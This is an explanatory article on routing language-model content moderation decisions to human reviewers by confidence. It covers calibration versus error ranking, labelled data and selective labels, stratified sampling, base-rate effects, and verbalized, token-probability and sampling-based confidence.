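# Using language model confidence to decide which content moderation cases go to human reviewers

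## How confidence-based routing works and what it assumes

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on violations. A moderation decision is a verdict on whether one post violates one policy. An action usually follows, such as removing the post, showing it to fewer people or leaving it alone. Platforms increasingly make these decisions with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow written instructions. The models are often right but sometimes make mistakes. With confidence-based routing, a platform gives each decision a score for how likely it is to be correct, acts automatically where the score is high, and sends the remaining posts to human reviewers.

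Human reviewers could not do all of this work. Meta's *How technology detects violations*, updated in October 2023, puts the volume on Facebook and Instagram at billions of pieces of content a day, and Meta's *Detecting violations* gives the number of reviewers as over 15,000. At one billion pieces a day, each reviewer would have to look at about 67,000. TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, according to company figures reported by IT-Online. That was about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 400 million uploads a day. Automated systems took down 97% of the removed videos. TikTok later reinstated 8,838,710 videos, nearly 5% of the number removed, but that figure excludes mistaken removals that nobody noticed and videos that should have been removed but stayed up. The digital rights group EFF, which is otherwise critical of automated moderation, acknowledges that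 it can also spare poorly paid reviewers some of the horrific material that damages their mental health.

### The path of one post

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe how platforms automated moderation before language models. Policy staff wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label examples, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. With a language model, the platform can put the policy in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, followed by the post. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers an open model built for this task, recommends a policy prompt in four parts: an instruction on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and a few short examples from near the line. The model returns 1 for a violation or 0 for none. The guide advises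 against words like "generally" and suggests providing a route to manual review wherever the policy leaves room for doubt.

Editing a policy in a prompt is much quicker than retraining a classifier, but the model's answer can depend on details that no human reader would care about. Hu (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of about 1,400 moderation items. In four of twelve tests, this reversed the model's leaning, from too many false alarms to too many misses or the other way round. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own and needs robust evaluation and other safeguards.

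Hu's benchmark includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools," which contains no slur. Of the models Hu tested, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. Suppose a platform's policy forbids calls to exclude people because of a disability, and its model wrongly outputs 0 for this sentence.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.62 to the answer 0 (leave the post up) and 0.38 to the answer 1 (remove it). Its confidence is 0.62, the probability of the answer it chose. Confidence applies to the decision, not the post, so a decision to remove a post can have a confidence of 0.95, and so can a decision to leave it up. The platform's software compares the confidence with a threshold, here 0.90. Since 0.62 is lower, the software escalates the post, which means it puts the post in a queue for a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's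 answer. The reviewer reads the post and takes it down. If the confidence had been 0.97, the post would have stayed up, and probably nobody at the platform would have looked at it unless a user complained.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loss from each outcome of this comparison. Trusting a correct decision causes none. Escalating a correct decision wastes a review, while escalating a wrong one uses a review to catch an error. Trusting a wrong decision lets the error reach users.

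### Ten thousand posts and 500 reviews

A hypothetical platform receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 300 (3%) violate its policy, and its staff can review 500. Its model misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable posts. Both rates are better than those of gpt-4.1-mini in Hu's tests, which missed 24.9% and wrongly flagged 5.7%, though those test sets include deliberately tricky items. The platform's model still makes 515 errors a day, 30 of them misses and 485 false alarms. It flags 755 posts, so the reviewers cannot check every flag, let alone search for misses among the 9,245 posts it passed.

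The model alone must decide 9,500 posts, however the platform chooses the 500 for review. Letting a model decide only the items it is confident about and pass on the others is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of items decided automatically, here 95%, and selective risk is the error rate on those items. If the platform picked its 500 posts at random, reviewers would see about 26 of the 515 errors and selective risk would stay at roughly 5%. If every error had a lower confidence than every correct decision, the 500 lowest-confidence posts would all be errors. Sending those to reviewers would leave 15 errors in the other 9,500 posts, a selective risk of 0.16%. A confidence signal is useful to the extent that it lowers selective risk from roughly 5% towards 0.16%.

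When a platform has a fixed number of reviewers, their capacity determines coverage (the share of cases the model decides). The goal is then to minimize selective risk (the model's error rate on those cases). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse approach, which sets a tolerable error rate and automates as many cases as that rate allows. A platform that has promised advertisers or a regulator a certain error rate would take this second approach and hire enough reviewers to handle the remaining cases.

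### Calibration and error ranking

Confidence scores can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and error ranking. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the decisions are correct, so four in five decisions made at 0.8 confidence should be right. Error ranking is good when wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than right ones, whatever the actual values are.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the simplest case of calibration without ranking, a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. On ten posts it might look like this:

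| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Decision | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

The calibration is perfect, and a platform with time to review three of these posts has no idea which three to take. A second model makes the same three mistakes with different figures:

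| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Decision | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

Average confidence is now 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.70, so the model is badly overconfident, but its three errors still have the three lowest confidence scores. A threshold of 0.95 sends exactly those posts to reviewers, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of zero. Someone who takes the scores literally might instead set the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one in ten decisions above it to be wrong, and would then escalate nothing.

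When the review queue has a fixed size, what matters is how well confidence ranks errors, because the platform simply takes the 500 posts with the lowest confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, which seems wrong for this use but right wherever a person or a cost formula has to treat confidence as a probability. A calibrated model whose confidence varies must also rank errors to some degree, because its decisions at 0.6 are wrong more often than its decisions at 0.9. The first model fails to rank errors because its confidence never varies. This can easily happen when violations are rare. A model that passed all 10,000 posts at a confidence of 0.97 would be perfectly calibrated and would catch none of the 300 violations.

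Real models show the patterns in both tables in milder form. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.127. But setting aside the half of the items on which it was least confident lowered its error rate only from 32% to 25%. Mistral-7B had a wider gap, 0.197, but the same procedure cut its error rate from about 26% to 12%, the largest gain of any model in the test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3Guard, a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest at telling the two apart, but its confidence figures were less reliable.

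### From the reject option to moderation thresholds

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than language models. Chow described the best rule for when to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. If a wrong decision costs 1 and a rejection costs *r*, a decision with probability *c* of being right costs 1 − *c* on average, so the system should reject whenever 1 − *c* is greater than *r*. For example, if a human review costs a fifth as much as an error, every decision with a confidence below 0.8 goes to review.

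Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to modern neural networks. The method takes a trained network, sorts a labelled sample by the network's confidence, and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate among the cases it classifies below a chosen target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target of 1%, it classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

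Content moderation began using thresholds independently. Palla and colleagues recount that the first automated tools were keyword filters and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. These tools either find a match or do not, whereas trained classifiers produce a score that needs a cut-off. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta announced that its systems would automatically remove more content of every kind where a violation was extremely likely, and that people would concentrate on cases where human review was essential. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a model that uses a written policy to label content. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026.

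### What the method takes for granted

Routing by confidence helps only if three assumptions hold, and each of them can fail while the other two are sound.

One assumption is that low confidence marks errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv define the ideal confidence signal as one that never gives a wrong decision more confidence than a right one, and add that nobody can expect to have it. On the platform with 10,000 posts, suppose that 200 of the model's 515 errors fall among the 500 least confident decisions. That is about eight times as many as a random choice would find. No reviewer would see the other 315 errors, which the model made with more confidence than the 200.

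Routing also assumes that people do better than the model on the posts they receive. The cost formula of Bachar and colleagues includes this assumption by counting every escalated error as caught. But the escalated posts tend to be the ones that are hard for the model, and they may be hard for a tired reviewer too. In the example, the model is wrong on 200 of the 500 escalated posts, or 40%. Reviewers who are wrong on 20% of these posts would halve the number of errors, but if they are also wrong on 40%, the 500 reviews would leave the number unchanged. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but this overall average doesn't show which of the two does better on the hardest posts.

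Finally, confidence-based routing assumes that future content will resemble the content on which the platform tested its threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only for new items drawn from the same distribution as the labelled sample. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer: ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, and novelty, where an item is unlike anything in the training data. A signal that detects ambiguity may miss novelty, and people who want to evade moderation have a strong incentive to produce novel content.

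A benchmark can also contain the same kinds of posts as a platform but a different share of violations, which can be enough to reverse which of two models makes fewer errors. Half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, and on that mix Gemma-2-9B is wrong 17% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 32%. If both models kept the same false alarm and miss rates on a platform where 3% of posts are violations, Gemma would be wrong on about 27% of posts and OLMo on about 11%, though OLMo would still miss more than half of the violations.

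## Collecting the labelled cases against which confidence is checked

To test a model's confidence, a platform needs to know which of the model's decisions were right, so people have to label posts as violating or acceptable. A wrong label can make a correct decision look like an error. Suppose the labels are wrong on a random 4% of the 10,000 posts in the running example. The model would then appear to make about 870 errors instead of 515, and some 380 of those would be correct decisions with a wrong label. Many of the 380 would have high confidence, so they would look like confident mistakes, which are the errors a platform most needs to find.

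### Crowds, experts and appeals

The cheapest labels come from crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. Several workers label each post, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) checked this method on hate speech from TikTok, using German-speaking workers. An expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of the items where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.65 versus 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

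Majority voting removes individual mistakes, but not errors that most of the workers share. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) found that workers' political views can make a crowd worse at identifying political posts. The methods that worked best took account of the workers' differing perspectives when combining their answers. If most of a crowd leans one way, labels chosen by a plain majority vote will reflect that leaning, and a model with the same leaning will appear more accurate than it is.

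Trained annotators who apply the platform's written policy are the more expensive choice. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own policy. Every batch of 2,500 contained four planted violations, and an annotator who missed any had to redo the batch. Agreement was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and between 0.36 (Spanish) and 0.65 (Turkish) by language. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. This made the labels more consistent but gave one person's reading of the policy a lot of weight, and nobody rechecked the tweets that all three annotators had passed.

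Training annotators before they start labelling can help them agree. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of posts that combine images and text, annotators first labelled a shared pilot set and reviewed their disagreements with an adjudicator. But training may also teach everyone the same wrong reading of a rule. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the people who measure moderation quality share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. If they and the model misread a rule in the same way, the model's mistakes count as correct, and labelling more posts won't reveal the problem.

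User appeals provide labelled cases with almost no extra work, because the platform has to handle them anyway. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed internally. This reversal rate is not the error rate of moderation as a whole, since users choose what to appeal. It also depends on how hard it is to appeal. In *AppealMod*, Atreja (2023) reports a field experiment in which users had to supply more information before a moderator read their appeal. Moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals but granted roughly as many as in the control group. The success rate among the appeals they read must therefore have been about three times as high, although nothing about the original decisions had changed.

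Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating the number of successful appeals as a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. In their example, a platform that has promised an error rate of at most 3% removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. The reversals alone are 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target regardless of how many wrongful removals were never appealed. This reasoning assumes that the second reviewer applied the same policy to the same evidence, because restoring a post out of goodwill or after a rule change doesn't prove that the removal was wrong. In this example, the conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were of that sort.

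A lower bound is much less useful for testing confidence, because the platform needs the error rate at each level of confidence. A removal that nobody appeals may be correct, or the user may have given up. Appeals against removals also provide no information about violations left online. Labels from trained annotators who cannot see the model's answer are therefore probably the best choice for the main test set. Successful appeals can supplement these labels with probable mistakes, including some made with high confidence.

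### Selective labels

The platform's reviewers already produce 500 labels a day, but all of them are for posts on which the model had low confidence, so they can't be used to test its high-confidence decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it in small loans, where nobody could know whether applicants whom loan officers rejected would have repaid. Lykouris and Weng (2024) note the same selection in moderation, where people review only the content that the AI has filtered for them.

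In the running example, reviewers find 200 errors among the 500 escalated posts, and nobody checks the other 9,500. D'Amour explains how to find the limits of what such data can establish by assuming first that every unseen case turned out well, then that every one turned out badly. Here, the labels alone place the model's overall error rate between 2% and 97%, though common sense suggests a narrower range.

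The gap also persists as the team develops the system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's score determines which outcomes its owner observes, and calls it naive to learn from those cases alone. A moderation team that improves its prompt using only escalated posts will fix mistakes on posts the model was already unsure about. If the model allows a post containing a new insult with 0.98 confidence, the post won't be escalated and the error will never enter the data.

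Moderators can fill gaps in their labels more easily than bankers or judges can, because someone can label almost any post, whereas a bank cannot observe the repayment of a loan it never made. To get labels for cases that reviewers would not otherwise see, a platform can send them some automated decisions at random. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021), which models a review queue ordered by a "badness score", likewise found that some random selection was necessary to stop the evaluations from depending on the algorithm's earlier choices.

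However, the 9,500 automated decisions contain only 315 errors, so 50 random checks a day would use a tenth of the review capacity and find fewer than two errors a day on average.

### Sampling across confidence bands and policies

Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of labels. The platform divides posts into bands by confidence, labels a random sample from each band, and weights the results by each band's share of all posts. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) apply the method in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* to estimate how many violations a moderation system misses. If band *h* contains *N<sub>h</sub>* of the *N* posts and its sample has an error rate of *p<sub>h</sub>*, the estimated overall error rate is the sum of (*N<sub>h</sub>* / *N*) × *p<sub>h</sub>* over all bands.

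Suppose the platform pays for 500 extra labels on one day's posts, in addition to the 500 that its reviewers produce anyway:

| Confidence | Posts | Labelled | Wrong in sample | Weight (posts per label) | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 (escalated) | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 2,000 | 200 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Above 0.98 | 7,500 | 300 | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 227 | | 515 |

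Without weights, the model appears to be wrong on 22.7% of posts. With weights, the estimate falls to 5.15% overall and to 3.3% for the 9,500 automated decisions, or 315 errors. The top band is the least certain part of the calculation, because each error found there adds 25 to the estimated total, and three errors in 300 labels are consistent with about 15 to about 220 errors in the whole band.

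The best division of the labels gives more to bands that are larger or more mixed. Wei and colleagues make each band's share proportional to its number of posts multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For the two upper bands in the table, that would be about 230 and 270 labels. Since nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, they recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each band first. They also recommend bands with equal numbers of posts. In a simulation on 1.7 million news-site comments, the best settings saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed. On six Reddit communities, the saving was between 15% and 42%. A poor score makes the method less efficient but cannot bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels and the weights restore the true mix.

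Some teams leave the weights out. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, considered weighting but decided against it, partly because the weight on a very large low-score band would be extreme. Unweighted results can still help to compare two models on the same items, but a platform cannot use them to work out how many errors it is making.

Sampling by confidence band alone will not produce enough examples of rare violations. If one policy accounts for 6 of the 300 daily violations, a random sample of 500 posts will usually contain none of them. The platform therefore needs a separate sample for each policy, drawn using the model's score for that policy. Pooling the policies can also hide differences in the labels. Tonneau and colleagues measured an average kappa across languages of 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. Splitting 1,000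 labels across five policies with three bands each would leave about 67 for each combination, so rare policies may have to use two bands.

### What the base rate does to flags

A benchmark in which half the items are harmful is in effect a stratified sample without the weights. Hu balanced harmful and benign items in Safety-Flag so that a model could not score well by flagging everything. The table shows what changes when violations are rarer, using gpt-4.1-mini's rates on that benchmark (5.7% false alarms and 24.9% misses) for 10,000 posts at three base rates. The lowest base rate is the 0.29% of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found to be hateful, averaged across eight languages.

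| Base rate | Violating posts | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Passed posts that violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,755 | 285 | 93% | 21% |
| 3% | 300 | 225 | 553 | 29% | 0.8% |
| 0.29% | 29 | 22 | 568 | 4% | 0.08% |

At a base rate of 3%, fewer than a third of the flags are correct, even though the model distinguishes the two kinds of post exactly as well as it did on the benchmark. The flags are less reliable because 9,700 of the 10,000 posts are now acceptable, which leaves more room for false alarms. Overall accuracy hides this change. It rises from about 85% to 94%, because most posts are acceptable and the model correctly passes most of them. Wei and colleagues give a starker example, a keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of toxic comments.

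The base rate also changes which decisions are more likely to be wrong. On the balanced benchmark, a decision to leave a post up is three times as likely to be wrong as a decision to remove one. On the platform, removals are wrong 71% of the time and decisions to leave a post up less than 1% of the time. A team that set its review rules from benchmark results would send reviewers the decisions to leave posts up, even though removals on the platform are far more likely to be wrong. For the same reason, confidence that matches accuracy on a balanced test set will be far too high for flags on the platform until the team corrects it for the platform's base rate.

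These figures assume that the false alarm and miss rates stay the same outside the benchmark, which they may not. Some of Hu's benign items are meant to provoke false alarms, so ordinary posts could produce fewer. But real platforms have difficult material too. When Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on their representative tweets, it caught a large share of the hate only by also flagging a great many tweets that were not hateful. A platform should measure both rates on its own posts, using weighted samples.

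### What to store with each label

A platform that keeps only the final verdict on each post cannot later change the cut-off for a violation or study why annotators disagreed. In the news-site data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people rated each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them said so. Because the dataset recorded the share of raters who called each comment toxic, the researchers could raise the cut-off to 83% or 95% and repeat their tests with rarer violations. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) measures how widely the individual ratings of each item spread, and tests whether a model can pick out the quarter of items with the most disagreement. Keeping an identifier for each annotator also lets a platform check whether one person or group is responsible for an unusual pattern.

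Each label also needs a record of the policy version the annotator used, because guidelines can change even during a labelling project. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and initially disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts. Discussion settled 21 of these disagreements and led the team to refine its guidelines. The team then applied the refined guidelines to the remaining groups of posts.

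Platforms that keep their policy in a prompt can change it in minutes, so their labels can go out of date just as fast. For example, if a platform bans calls for exclusion in June, an "acceptable" label from May on the sentence about excluding disabled children from public schools is no longer correct. A model that follows the June policy and flags the sentence with 0.95 confidence would be scored as confidently wrong against the May label. If each label is stored with the policy version it was made under, the platform can find the labels that the new rule affects and have people redo only those.

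## Getting a confidence figure out of a language model

A moderation model that follows its prompt outputs only a 1 or a 0, so the platform needs another way to measure the model's confidence in each decision. It can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, read the probability the model assigned to its answer, repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or use a score from a moderation service. The table compares these four methods on the running example of 10,000 posts a day.

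| Signal | Calls per day | Access needed | Possible values for a yes/no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 10,000 (20,000 if asked separately) | The model's text output | In practice, a few round numbers |
| Token-probability confidence | 10,000 | Probabilities of the answer tokens | Any value from 0.5 to 1 |
| Sampling agreement, five answers | 50,000 | Text output and control of the temperature | Three |
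| Moderation-service score | 10,000 | An account with the service | Any value from 0 to 1 |

### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is a figure that the model writes as part of its answer. For the post about excluding disabled children from public schools, the prompt might read:

> Policy: posts must not call for the exclusion of people because of a disability. Does the post below violate this policy? Answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. Then write a whole number from 0 to 20 for how likely your answer is to be correct, where 20 means certain.

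If the model returns "0, 17", the platform's software divides 17 by 20 and records a confidence of 0.85. On a scale from *l* to *u*, a reported number *c* becomes (*c* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*), so an 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.78, not 0.80. Models rarely get the format wrong. When Hu asked for a verdict and a number from 1 to 10, the software failed to read only 2 of 8,388 outputs.

The scale a model is given affects how useful its confidence scores are. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up between 78% and 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. In every model, a scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones modestly better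 than 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is ideal.

Clustered confidence figures are a problem for a review queue because they produce ties. Suppose a platform can review 500 posts, and 300 posts have a confidence below 0.90 while another 2,400 have exactly 0.90. After sending the 300 to reviewers, the platform has to pick 200 of the 2,400 at random.

A model can give its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten bands, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). For a yes/no decision, the lower five bands are odd, because a verdict that is more likely wrong than right should be reversed. It is probably still better to keep the full scale and escalate anything below half than to start the scale at 50. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of their scale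 to 60, the models kept giving numbers near the top and the confidence became less informative.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for verbalized confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration*. On factual questions, the confidence figures that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude wrote were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the gap between confidence and accuracy. But most of these models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the team estimated them from ten repeated answers. The result therefore mainly shows that written confidence was better calibrated than agreement between repeated answers. Phrases such as "likely" also worked much better when the team gave each one a value based on accuracy on separate test questions instead of the meaning people gave it in a survey. For ChatGPT on science questions, this cut the average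 gap from 0.166 to 0.064. A platform with labelled posts can use the same method to set values for any set of confidence bands.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and report their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Verbalized confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities showed no such consistent gap. The study used knowledge questions, but if moderation is similar, high verbalized confidence may mean only that the model would stick to its verdict.

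### Does asking change the verdict?

Asking a model for its confidence changes the prompt, which can change the answer. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured this in a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several choices so that researchers can separate their effects. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The prompt asked for the two labels separately or together (in either order), presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and either did or did not ask for a confidence from 0% to 100%. Each model labelled all the tweets three times under each of the twelve resulting designs.

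Asking did change the labels. The share of tweets labelled offensive rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech fell by 1.0 point. The effect varied between models:

| Model | Change in offensive labels (points) | Change in hate speech labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
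| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 | +1.4 | +2.7 |

The average fall in hate speech labels comes entirely from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama in the test. Among the other six models, these labels rose by 0.9 points on average. The direction of change is much more consistent across models for offensive language. These are net changes, so any labels that flipped in opposite directions cancel out.

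On 10,000 posts, a shift of 2.3 percentage points would mean 230 extra flags, nearly half of the daily review capacity. But the models labelled roughly four in five of these tweets offensive, so the shift could be quite different on a platform where 3% of posts are violations.

A platform can keep the confidence question from affecting the verdict by asking it in a second call, after the model has answered. This doubles the number of calls, and in Tian and colleagues' tests it often made calibration worse. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.131 with two steps and 0.068 with one. It is cheaper to run the labelled posts with and without the confidence question and check whether accuracy falls. At the prices in Reiter and colleagues' experiment, adding the question to 10,000 GPT-5.4 calls costs about $1.90.

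Batching saves far more, about 76% of the cost, but it also changes the confidence figures. Confidence in the offensive-language labels for the same tweets was 6.6 points lower on average when the model received them six at a time. If a platform tests a threshold of 0.90 on single posts and then switches to batches, it will escalate more posts than it planned.

The experiment also supports Kumaran's doubts. On average, stated confidence differed by only 0.05 to 0.06 from the model's rate of agreement with itself under another design, but by 0.11 to 0.16 from its rate of agreement with the human majority. Confidence helped find unstable labels, at least in the better models. Given one tweet whose label changed between designs and one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 had lower confidence on the first about 93% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for Llama 3.1 8B.

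### Reading the probability of the answer

Token-probability confidence needs no extra question. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The platform takes the logits of the permitted answers and ignores the rest. For the post about disabled children, suppose the logit is 14.49 for "0" (leave up) and 14.00 for "1" (remove):

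P(0) = e<sup>14.49</sup> / (e<sup>14.49</sup> + e<sup>14.00</sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.49</sup>) = 0.62

Only the difference between the logits matters. Commercial services that reveal this information usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, which lead to the same result. Here they might be −0.529 and −1.019, which correspond to probabilities of 0.589 and 0.361. The remaining 0.05 belongs to tokens that are not permitted answers, so the software divides both probabilities by 0.95 and again gets 0.62 and 0.38.

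Recording the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling is useful because rescaling can hide a low total. If "0" had 0.03 and "1" had 0.01, the rescaled confidence would be 0.75, although the model had a 0.96 probability of writing something else, such as a refusal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the figure also depends on which tokens count as the answer. A "1" with a space before it may be a separate token from "1", in which case the software should add the two probabilities. Hu supplied the start of the answer, up to the verdict, and read the probabilities at that point. For guard models, Hu used each model's own pair of answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

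The labels can distort these probabilities. When Hu swapped the answer letters in one test, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the violations in a set of moral judgments to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The content was identical, so much of the difference between the logits must have come from the letters or their order.

Asking twice, with the labels swapped the second time, can remove some of this bias. Suppose the content contributes *e* to the logit difference in favour of leaving the post up, and the label contributes *b*. The first prompt gives *e* + *b*, the second gives *e* − *b*, and their average is *e*. In the example, the first difference is 0.49. If the second is −0.91, the average is −0.21, which gives the right answer, removing the post, with a confidence of 0.55. That is still low enough for the post to go to a reviewer. The method doubles the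 number of model calls and assumes that the bias is equally strong both ways. A platform could first test the swap on its labelled posts, since some models may not need the correction. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept the same leaning in all three of Hu's tests.

Some systems also compute entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. For a yes/no decision with probability *p* for one answer, it is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). A confidence of 0.62 gives an entropy of 0.96 bits, 0.90 gives 0.47, and 0.97 gives 0.19. Entropy falls whenever confidence rises, so for yes/no decisions both measures rank posts in the same order from most to least certain. With three or more answers, entropy can distinguish posts that have the same top probability. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have a lower entropy than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

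### Asking the same question several times

A platform without access to token probabilities can estimate them by asking the model the same question several times. The estimate, called sampling agreement, is the share of answers that match the most common one. If the model returns 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 for a post, the decision is 0 and the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. The prompt needs only the policy, the post and the instruction to answer 1 or 0.

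The answers vary only if the temperature is above zero. Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before the model picks a token. With two possible answers whose logits differ by *d*, the probability of the favoured answer is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>), where *T* is the temperature. For the example post, that is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at 0.5. At zero, the model would in principle give the same answer every time, so every post would have perfect agreement. The platform therefore has to use the same temperature in testing and in live use.

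Five answers to a yes/no question can produce only three levels of agreement (0.6, 0.8 and 1), so thousands of posts will tie. Ten answers allow six levels, but one of them is an even split with no majority. Agreement also depends heavily on chance. If the model has a 62% chance of answering "yes" for a post, five answers will all match about 10% of the time, giving the post the highest agreement score. If the chance is 90%, they will all match 59% of the time. More samples reduce the noise, but Tian and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in ChatGPT's calibration when they increased the number of samples from 10 to 20.

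For a model that answers immediately, sampling is an expensive way to get a noisy estimate of a number that a single call could supply. In Hu's tests with five answers per item, sampling was also worse than token probability at ranking errors for all six general-purpose models.

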